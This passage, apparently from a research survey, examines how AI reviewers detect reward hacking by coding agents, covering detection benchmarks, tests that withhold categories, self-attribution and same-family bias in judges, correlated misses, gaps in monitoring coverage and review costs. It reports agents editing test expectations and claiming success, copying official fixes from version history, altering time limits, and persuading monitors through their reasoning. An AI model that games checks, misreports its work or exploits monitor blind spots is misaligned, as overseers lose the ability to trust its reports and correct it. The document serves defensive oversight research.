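The clearest evidence comes from *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with one fixed prompt on six public collections. For the four strongest models that completed every collection, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower and recall about 25 to 28 points lower on TRACE and MALT than on the other four collections. MALT is METR's collection of agent sessions, and like TRACE it contains long sessions with many tool calls. Quan and colleagues point out that the collections differ in session length, type of task, type of hack and labeling method, so the comparison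 can't isolate one cause.

Accuracy depends on how obvious the hack is. The same four models were 98 to 100 percent accurate when the hack was a rewritten scoring function, but 54 to 72 percent accurate when it interfered with the agent's surroundings, such as by changing a time limit so that slow code passed. There were at most 43 examples of this kind.

Synthetic hacks have exact labels, but they may not resemble what agents do by themselves. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found that agents doing machine-learning research rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it. To build their collection, HackBench, they therefore had a model insert hacks into 128 real sessions and adjust the later outputs to match. They also included 41 sessions with natural hacks. The median session has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

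Claude Opus 5 was the best reviewer on HackBench. On average, it found 72.6 percent of the hacking commands in a session, and 69.7 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Finding specific commands is harder than deciding whether a session contains a hack. Every session in HackBench contains one, so the results don't show how often Opus 5 would wrongly flag an honest agent. The natural examples are also a skewed sample, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates, and any natural hack it missed was left out of the test.

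Reviewers also receive different amounts of evidence. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on command-line sessions with and without the agent's commentary. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the reward hacking when it saw the full session and 44 percent when it saw only the actions and their outputs. Zheng and colleagues gave their judge a transcript and score but no records from the grader, and it was right only 36.4 percent of the time.

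Cutting text from a transcript can help one reviewer and hurt another. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning, the AUC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while the AUC of the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC dropped to 0.879 when a weaker model chose excerpts for it to read. A reviewer's published accuracy therefore depends on the whole setup, including how the transcript was prepared.

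The prompt and scoring can change the result even on the same sessions. In the *RH-Detect* test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 82.5 percent accurate on TRACE and MALT combined. Even if all its errors were on TRACE, it correctly judged at least 68 percent of the TRACE sessions when shown them one at a time. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's macro F1 of 45 percent on single sessions unless the setup made a large difference.

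The benefit of naming the behavior in the reviewer's prompt is less clear. Kimi K2.5 caught most hacks without being told the loophole, but the loophole was redefining the test function, which is fairly conspicuous. In Hodoscope's prompt experiment, adding real examples helped weaker reviewers but made a strong one worse. None of these comparisons shows how well a reviewer finds a subtle hack that its prompt doesn't describe.

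### A test with whole categories withheld

A reviewer's score on known hacks doesn't measure how often it catches unanticipated ones, because every hack in the answer key is one that somebody recognized. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes this limit explicit. It plants loopholes in tasks and records when an agent uses one. Every hack it records is real, but it can't detect hacks that use any other loophole.

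If the answer key is incomplete, a reviewer's discovery of a new hack can even count as an error. Suppose a collection contains 100 known hacks and 50 that are labeled "honest" because nobody has recognized them. A reviewer catches 90 of the known hacks and 10 of the others. Those 10 count as false alarms, and its reported recall is 90 percent, although it caught only 100 of the 150 hacks, or 67 percent.

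Quan and colleagues come closest to testing new kinds of hack. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacks in five collections and tested it on a sixth, repeating this with each collection as the test set. Training raised the average AUC from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one collection AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Most types of hack appeared in several collections, so the model had usually seen similar examples. Only deception, in MALT, and rewriting the scoring code, in *Countdown-Code*, appeared in a single collection. MALT also contains other types of hack, so its overall result doesn't isolate deception. Every hack in *Countdown-Code* rewrote the scoring code, and the trained model reached an AUC of 0.999 there without having trained on that type. However, the untrained model had already reached 0.969, so this type was easy to recognize.

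A fair test for a prompted reviewer would withhold harder categories too:

1. Sort the known hacks by how they work, and choose one category to withhold, such as copying fixes from the version history. Remove it from the rubric, the examples, and any sessions used to adjust the prompt or cutoff score. Keep the general definition of reward hacking.
2. Run the same reviewer on the same sessions with two rubrics, one that describes the category and one that doesn't. Set both versions to the same false-positive rate, for example 1 percent. The difference in recall shows how much the reviewer depends on the description.
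3. Include honest sessions that use the same commands, such as an agent tracing a bug through the version history. Add a large random sample of ordinary sessions to measure the false-positive rate.
4. Count a hack as caught only if the reviewer cites the right action and explains why it defeats the purpose of the task. The people who decide this shouldn't know which rubric the reviewer had. They should also read the flagged "honest" sessions before counting them as false alarms.
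5. Repeat the test for each category and report the results separately, because a good average could hide a category that the reviewer misses completely.

Each category needs enough hacks to compare the rubrics. If the reviewer catches 35 of 50 hacks, its recall is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. With only ten hacks per category, the interval would be too wide to show anything but a very large difference between the rubrics.

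A reviewer may know about a category of hack from its training data even if the prompt leaves it out. For example, it might recognize copied fixes because its training data described the SWE-bench loophole. A stricter test would keep the reviewer model and its prompt unchanged until people discover a new kind of hack, then run the reviewer on sessions that contain it. This could take months, and the developer might withdraw the model in the meantime, so a model with downloadable weights would be safer.

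Both versions would probably still overestimate how well the reviewer finds hacks that nobody has recognized, because the test can include only categories that people eventually noticed, and those may be easier to notice.

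## When the reviewer and the agent come from the same model family

A developer reviewing its coding agent can usually use another copy of the same model, or a closely related one, as a capable reviewer. OpenAI used its own models to judge ChatGPT conversations, and on *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged programs written by an agent that ran on GPT-5. Such a reviewer may be too lenient with the agent for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies.

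The invented billing session shows how these three problems differ. The agent changed a test's expected value from 17.96 to 17.95 and reported success. If the user then asks the agent whether the change was right, self-attribution bias may lead it to defend the edit because the edit is in its own earlier message. A separate copy of the model did not make the edit, but family preference may lead it to find the closing message convincing because it would have used much the same words. With a shared mistake, the new value may look correct to the copy because it learned, as the agent did, that billing programs normally drop fractions of a cent.

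### Judging its own earlier turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rates the same action differently depending on where the action appears in the conversation. The study used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the model rates a code patch given in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the patch is in the model's own last message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single response.

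One experiment used bugs from SWE-bench, whose tests show which patches work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using AUC (here, the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one). It fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The leniency raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working patches.

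In another experiment, on security, the researchers added code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe programming, then kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. The largest changes came in simulated office work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

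Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch, or that another model had, usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model rated something it had really produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches laid out as if Sonnet had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A reviewer can therefore get an excellent result in a test on other models' code but do worse when it judges its own.

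Most of the reviewers in the earlier sections read the transcript in a new conversation, so self-attribution bias should hardly affect them. It is a bigger problem for a developer who asks the agent about its own conduct at the end of a session, which is tempting because the model has already processed the whole session and the question takes little extra compute. Self-attribution bias may partly explain why models' accounts of their own cheating were unreliable in AISI's study. A review tool could also introduce the bias by accident if it loads the transcript as a live chat, with the agent's messages where the reviewer's own messages would go. Pasting the transcript into the user's message as text avoids this.

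These experiments used short exchanges with one or a few actions. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long sessions or sessions where a summary had replaced the earlier messages, so the size of the bias in those sessions is unknown.

### Family preference and real quality

If a Claude reviewer gives Claude agents better marks than other agents, the Claude agents may have done better work. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how badly this difference in quality can distort a measurement of favoritism. They had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of chat answers, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so any answers from its family came from another model. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

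| Family of the answers | Won with its own family's judge (%) | Won with the other three judges, average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

Comparing how different judges score the same answers, as the table does, is a fairer test of bias than comparing one judge's scores for its own family and for the others, because the second comparison also depends on the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0 percent and the other families an average of 46.0 percent, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent, so it looks fair. But all the judges tended to score Qwen's answers high and Yi's low. When the answers are kept fixed, the Yi judge favored its own family exactly as much as the Qwen judge did, a bias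 that the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden. Across the four families, the gap between a judge's scores for its own family and for the others had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers.

The preference seems to come largely from familiar wording. The judges found their own family's text about twice as predictable per token as other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61 percent. The order of the answers mattered much more than family. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4 percent of pairs.

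Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own work when it contains none of their own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored their own and the others' choices from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher scores on average, but other judges tended to like the same choices. The researchers controlled for quality and for each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that used just two neighboring scores at least 81 percent of the time on every criterion. The remaining advantage was 0.003 points, which fits the idea that most of the preference comes from wording. Chae and colleagues doubt the familiarity explanation, since each model's choices followed a recognizable pattern that it could have found familiar.

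They also found that labels alone changed the scores. Judges gave the same choices 0.43 points more when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of who had made them. This result differs less than it seems to from the finding that naming the author of a patch hardly matters. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5 percent. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label moved the overall score by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Judging code probably also depends less on taste than judging a story does. A transcript often names the agent's model in its settings or commit messages, and the name is easy to replace before review.

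A strong judge can have this bias too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, where a fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own. Several models that reliably told good answers from bad ones still favored their own work. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, rather than overall, reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average. I would treat the exact figure with some caution because answers counted as equal if their average scores from two other AI judges were within 0.25 points, while those two judges differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer. A reviewer could still easily use the same method by deciding separately whether the agent changed a test, whether it had permission, and whether it told the user.

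All of this evidence comes from chat answers, stories and proposals, where quality is partly a matter of style. A reviewer has less room for bias when deciding whether an agent deleted a test. Its preference for its own model family should matter most when the verdict depends on how convincing the agent's explanation sounds.

### Mistakes that models share

Two agents can make the same mistake without either having seen the other's work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program. This time coding agents wrote it, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 planned programs, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran each of those 48 on a million random inputs.

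Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both had at least one failure, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

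Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the original average, and two other programs can easily outvote it. About 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of a mistake that most of the faulty programs shared.

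Ron and colleagues measured correlation between agents that each wrote a program. They didn't test whether a reviewer would overlook the wrong circle in someone else's code. Noticing that mistake may be easier than writing the code correctly from scratch.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at both kinds of correlation, using exam questions. The measure they built on compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

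similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree in this way on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same, and to take each model's confidence into account.

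Nine of the models then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. These judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. Judges also favored models from other developers that made mistakes similar to their own. More capable models made mistakes that were more alike, so this problem may be growing.

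In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 open-weight models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and models then checked the answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking across families therefore improved the results most. The researchers suggest that newer models gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while solving. Qwen3 models visibly rechecked their work in 96 percent of answers, while older Qwen2.5 and Llama models did so in 1 to 2 percent. The mistakes that remain after this rechecking are likely to be ones the model can't detect, and a copy of the model probably won't detect them either.

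The same reasoning should apply to a coding agent's honest mistakes, since agents usually test and reread their own code. It applies less to deliberate reward hacking. Since o3 could report to METR that its plan for the graphics routine wasn't what the user wanted, a copy of o3 reading the transcript should be able to flag the problem. Behavior that neither the agent nor the reviewer would identify as wrong is harder to catch, and nobody is likely to have listed it in a rubric. A reviewer from another family may miss it too. Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing wrong when IQuest-Coder-V1, a model from a different developer, searched the version history for the official fix.

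### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of hacks. If they miss them independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of cases, they both miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If each misses 30 percent and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 percent.

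| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Hacks both miss (%) | Extra hacks the second reviewer catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.25 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 24.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of the second reviewer, but running it costs just as much. A single reviewer that missed 15 percent would miss less than this pair.

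The correlation in the formula is between two reviewers. If they also share blind spots with the agent, each reviewer misses more of its hacks. Suppose two reviewers from the agent's family each miss 40 percent of its hacks instead of 30. With the same correlation of 0.5, 28 percent of the hacks would be missed by both.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a real example of judges sharing errors, though with small models and wrong programs instead of hacks. Three judges reviewed about 210 programs by Qwen3-1.7B that failed hidden tests, and accepted 44.5, 60.0 and 25.7 percent of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 7 percent of the programs would have passed all three. In fact 16.4 percent did, with a confidence interval of about 12 to 22 percent, even though one judge came from a different family.

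### Skill against ancestry

The same experiment is also evidence against choosing a reviewer by family alone. The judges differed in how many correct programs they accepted as well as how many wrong ones:

| Judge | Relation to the model that wrote the programs | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same model | 44.5 | 88.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Different family | 60.0 | 86.9 |
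| Qwen3-8B | Larger model, same family | 25.7 | 94.9 |

The reviewer from a different family did worse at judging the model than the model did at judging itself, and the larger model from the same family did best on both measures. Llama-3.1-8B, also from a different family, was useless as a reviewer because it rejected nearly everything under one prompt and accepted nearly everything under another.

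Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, likewise found that how well a panel detected sabotaged code depended more on the skill of individual reviewers than on their model families.

A model's size or tier doesn't reliably predict how well it reviews. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at reviewing 150 code changes in three programming languages.

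A reviewer can even be biased toward its family and still be the best choice. In this invented example, two reviewers with the same false-positive rate look for hacks by two agents:

| Reviewer | Agent A's hacks caught (%) | Agent B's hacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 80 | 90 |
| From B's family | 70 | 70 |

The reviewer from agent A's family has 10 points lower recall on A's hacks than on the other agent's, while the other reviewer has the same recall on both. This looks like a family effect, but a team that switched to the other reviewer to avoid the bias would catch 10 fewer of every 100 hacks by agent A. The useful figure for choosing a reviewer is its recall on the agent it will review.

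### Evidence from coding sessions

None of these studies cleanly measures how well a reviewer judges full coding sessions by agents from its own model family. The closest is *BaitBench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged agents from both families. GPT-5.4 flagged more runs overall. After adjusting for that, Prasad and colleagues found that each judge was slightly more lenient toward its own family than the other judge was, by 0.8 percentage points for Claude and 2.5 points for GPT-5.4. Both confidence intervals include zero, though GPT-5.4's barely does, and they conclude that the effect was not significant. GLM-5.2, a judge from a third family, also labeled about the same share of runs as hacks. These results are reassuring, but the judges knew so much about the planted shortcuts that they had little room to be lenient or to share the agent's mistake.

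*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares code review in the same session, by the same model in a new session, and by models from other developers. This design is well suited to separating self-attribution bias from family effects. However, no raw output is on record for the 360 same-model reviews, so that half of the comparison is hard to recheck. The models from other developers also judged only the code, with or without its requirements, and not the session that produced it.

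*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) examines whether Claude should review Codex's code or Codex should review Claude's. It measures a review by whether the final program is more correct, counting both the bugs the reviewer fixes and those it introduces. This is a sensible test of code review, but it can't reveal much about reward hacking, because a program that an agent copied from the official fix is also correct.

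Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows why it is hard to tell from a single incident whether a reviewer failed because it shared the agent's model family. The monitor that missed most of the agent's actions was probably a Claude model too, but it flagged far more of them when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning. Much of the failure therefore came from the monitor being persuaded by that reasoning, and nobody has reported whether a model from another family would have been less persuaded.

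A direct test would collect sessions from several families of agents, with hacks that people have confirmed, and have a reviewer from each family read all of them. Each review would use the same prompt in a new conversation. As in the comparison of chat judges, the analysis should compare different reviewers on the same sessions. Otherwise, if an agent's hacks are easy to spot, reviewers from its family could seem strict toward it. The sessions should include hacks that the prompt doesn't describe, because a detailed rubric could hide a blind spot that the agent and reviewer share.

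### Which remedy for which effect

| Remedy | Self-attribution bias | Family preference | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Removes most of it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Reviewer from another family | Avoids it | Reduces it | Reduces them, if the reviewer is skilled enough |
| Mixed panel | Avoids it, if each member starts fresh | Dilutes it | Catches mistakes that at least one member recognizes |
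| Evidence from running the code | Makes the verdict depend less on opinion | Makes the verdict depend less on style | Can expose them, if the test doesn't contain the same mistake |

Giving the reviewer a fresh context is the easiest decision. It takes more compute than asking a follow-up question, because the reviewer has to process the transcript again, but it addresses the effect that has been measured best on code, out of the three. There is little reason to keep a reviewer in the agent's own conversation when its verdict matters.

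Using a reviewer from another model family is worthwhile if it is about as good as the one it replaces. Some companies won't want to send private code to a competitor, though they could run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. Switching can also help less than expected when the two models make similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found with models from different developers.

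When a panel mixes model families, the rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the choice of reviewers. Averaging the verdicts, as CAISI did with its three reviewers, can cancel the benefit of including a different family. If people instead read every session that any reviewer flags, they keep that benefit but have more false alarms to read. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent sessions would together flag up to 10 percent of them. The extra reading may bring few discoveries, since the best reviewers on TRACE agreed on most sessions. A team could start with a small sample, count the confirmed hacks that each reviewer alone caught, and drop any reviewer that adds almost none.

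Running the code gives the reviewer evidence besides another model's opinion. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers had agents write programs for games and online services, some with built-in checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. The agents' own checks missed half or more of the failures in four of five domains. A simple rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number missed less than 10 percent in three domains.

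The agents could recognize the failures. Codex had written inadequate checks, but when Cao and colleagues later showed it the records of one game, it judged the program to be failing in 94 percent of the failing episodes and in 9 percent of those where the change was harmless. This study tested unattended programs rather than reviews of coding sessions. The simple rule also needs an outcome that a program can count, so it couldn't be used in the domain where the program had to compile a report and couldn't tell whether the report was correct.

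The best evidence about a coding session usually comes from tests that existed before the agent started work. In the billing session, rerunning the original test would show that the shop still charges 17.95. New tests are less reliable if a model from the agent's family writes them. A model that confuses the two circles in the missile program could make the same mistake in the test's expected answer, and the faulty program would pass.

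## What it costs to review every session

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an AI reviewer was reading nearly everything done by the coding agents its own staff use. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and it read whole sessions, including the chain of thought and the tool calls. It covered tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic went unreviewed, mostly from custom or local setups. Most of the problems it found came from agents that were too eager to get around restrictions while finishing a task.

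OpenAI's monitor raised alerts of moderate severity on about 1,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one session in 20,000. A reviewer with Kimi K2.5's false-positive rate of 4.7 percent would have raised about 940,000 false alarms on 20 million sessions. OpenAI's monitor may make far fewer mistakes. It may also require much stronger evidence before it raises an alert, which would lower its recall.

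The account's main evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with behavior nobody had reported. But employees probably report what gets in their way, so this is little evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that quietly weakens a test.

The uncovered 0.1 percent is also a concern because it could amount to as many as 20,000 sessions in 20 million. Those sessions aren't a random selection, since unusual behavior may happen in unusual setups. Rein and Kaufman later found gaps in OpenAI's coverage (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

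OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system as of the end of October. It now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. The audits matter most for finding unanticipated behavior, because the recorded incidents are already known.

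OpenAI hasn't published what its review system costs to run. A researcher who worked on the system has said that several monitors, including older models, read each session, which multiplies the cost.

### A formula and a worked bill

The cost of reviewing *N* sessions is

cost = *N* × (*R* × *i* + *W* × *o* + *a* × *h*)

*R* is the number of tokens the reviewer reads per session, and *i* is the price of an input token. *W* is the number of tokens it writes, including its reasoning, and *o* is the price of an output token. *a* is the share of sessions that raise an alert, and *h* is the cost of having a person check one alert.

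Suppose a team has 100,000 sessions of 200,000 tokens each, and the reviewer writes 2,000 tokens about each session. *TraceBench* (2026) lists August 2026 prices per million input and output tokens: $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and $0.30 and $1.20 for MiniMax M2.7. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The developers of these models all have newer ones, which may cost more or less.

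| Reviewer | Reading one session ($) | Writing about it ($) | 100,000 sessions ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 6,240 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 21,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 105,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 106,000 |

Reading makes up about 95 percent of each bill, so asking for shorter explanations would save little. But if long reasoning raised output from 2,000 tokens per session to 20,000, the Opus bill would rise from $105,000 to $150,000.

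The table leaves out human time, which is harder to price. Nobody appears to have published how long it takes a person to check an alert about a coding agent. The nearest figure is for voice agents. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) roughly estimates that a trained person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a 5-minute session, so three people who each scored the same 100 sessions would spend about 35 hours in total. AI judges could do the same work for a few dollars. A coding session may run for hours, but the person checking an alert can start from the actions the AI reviewer cited.

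Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $25:

| Sessions that raise an alert (%) | Alerts | Hours of human time | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 125,000 |

If 5 percent of sessions trigger alerts, having people review those alerts costs more than using Opus as the reviewer and six times as much as using Haiku. That alert rate is realistic, since Kimi K2.5's error rates would produce a slightly higher one. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* also describes a study in which AI models caught about 98 percent of reward hacking but raised more false alarms than people could handle at scale.

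A more expensive reviewer can cost less overall if it raises fewer false alarms. Opus costs 84 cents more per session than Haiku, so if each false alarm costs $25, Opus breaks even when it raises 3.4 fewer per 100 sessions. If Haiku's false-positive rate is below 3.4 percent, Opus can't save enough to cover its higher price, and the team has to decide whether the extra recall is worth the added cost.

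### Published costs

No one seems to have published the cost of reviewing a full coding session for misconduct. Meridian Labs, for example, describes how to run Inspect Scout on thousands of transcripts but doesn't give the cost. Two papers give figures for related work.

*AgentHER* (2026) uses AI judges to check the records of web-browsing agents so that failed attempts can serve as training data for other goals. One judge costs about $0.0006 per record, and two together cost about $0.001, or $2.98 for 3,000 records. At Haiku's prices, $0.0006 would pay for reading fewer than 600 tokens, so these figures are not a usable estimate of the cost of reading a long coding session.

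*Insights Generator* (2026) is closer to an open-ended search. It uses Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to look for patterns across a whole collection of agent transcripts. A run cost $44 on average, about $17 on one benchmark and $71 on another with longer transcripts. A single coding agent given the same job cost about $5 and took 15 minutes instead of 48. These prices are per collection, so they don't directly show the cost per session. A team that ran Insights Generator every week on collections like these would spend about $2,300 a year, which is less than an engineer's monthly salary in many places.

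### Comparison with the agent's own bill

Reviewing a long session costs much less than producing it, because the agent processes its whole context again at every turn. Suppose a session has 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The agent processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the next, and 200,000 on the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

The reviewer reads the finished transcript once, which is 200,000 tokens, or about one fiftieth as many.

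The difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens because of caching. Providers can store context they have already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. For GPT-5.5, the price drops from $5 to $0.50 per million tokens. Of the agent's 10.1 million input tokens, 9.9 million are repeats, so caching cuts its input cost from $50.50 to $5.95. The reviewer's input costs $1.00, with no discount because it is reading the session for the first time. With caching, the agent's input costs about six times as much as the reviewer's.

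For a session of *n* equal turns, this ratio is

agent's input cost / reviewer's input cost = 1 + *d*(*n* − 1)/2

Here *d* is the cached price as a fraction of the full price, which is 0.1. The ratio is 5.95 with 100 turns but only 1.45 with 10, so review is a smaller share of the bill for long sessions than for short ones.

The session's cost also includes output tokens. If the agent wrote 40,000 of the session's tokens, those cost $1.20 and bring the total to $7.15. A GPT-5.5 reviewer would add 15 percent to that, and a Haiku reviewer would add 3 percent. A 15 percent increase is substantial but hardly prohibitive for a company that already pays for agents on this scale.

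The kernel-evidence study recorded 4,047 sessions by Claude Haiku 4.5, with a median length of 8.8 seconds. They cost about $164 in total, or 4 cents each, and would have cost nearly $1,000 without caching. Of the agents' 982 million input tokens, 938 million were cached, largely because the software sent the same tool descriptions at every turn. That left only about 11,000 uncached input tokens per session. A Haiku reviewer that read that many tokens and wrote 500 would cost about 1.3 cents per session, a third of what the agent cost.

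Caching also lowers the cost of asking a reviewer several questions about the same session. If the transcript comes first in the prompt and the question last, a team can ask GPT-5.5 five separate questions for $1.40 in reading costs instead of $5.00. The discount doesn't carry over between models, so a team using a panel of different models pays full price for each one. Caching also saves little when a reviewer judges the actions with the reasoning hidden and then again with it shown, because the two versions of the transcript soon differ.

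At the same prices, asking the agent about its own conduct at the end of the session costs 10 cents, because the agent rereads 200,000 cached tokens. Giving the transcript to a new copy with a fresh context costs $1.00, but the extra 90 cents a session lets the team avoid most of the self-attribution bias.

### When a sample is enough

A team doesn't have to read every session to discover a behavior that keeps recurring. If the behavior occurs in a share *q* of sessions, the chance that at least one case appears in a random sample of *n* is

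1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs in one in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one case, even though the average number of cases in a sample that size is one. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 30,000 sessions.

The reviewer also has to recognize the case. With recall *r*, the chance of at least one correct flag is 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ:

| Recall (%) | Chance of a correct flag in 10,000 sessions (%) | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
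|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 30,000 |
| 70 | 50 | 42,800 |
| 50 | 39 | 59,900 |
| 20 | 18 | 149,800 |

These figures assume that the reviewer has the same chance of detecting each case, so they don't apply to behavior that it classifies as normal. Methods that look for groups of similar notes also need more than one case. Even with perfect recall, a sample needs about 63,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least three cases.

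People then have to find the real cases among the false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a sample of 30,000 sessions would produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases. Checking them at $25 each would cost about $7,500, on top of the $31,500 for Opus to read the sample.

Sampling works well for common behavior. If agents overstate their success in 5 percent of sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 3.7 and 6.5 percent. Reviewing those sessions with Opus would cost $1,050. A sample of that size is enough to compare two models, find a broken benchmark task, or decide whether a problem deserves its own scanner. Once a sample has revealed a new trick, the team can write a scanner for it and run it on every stored session.

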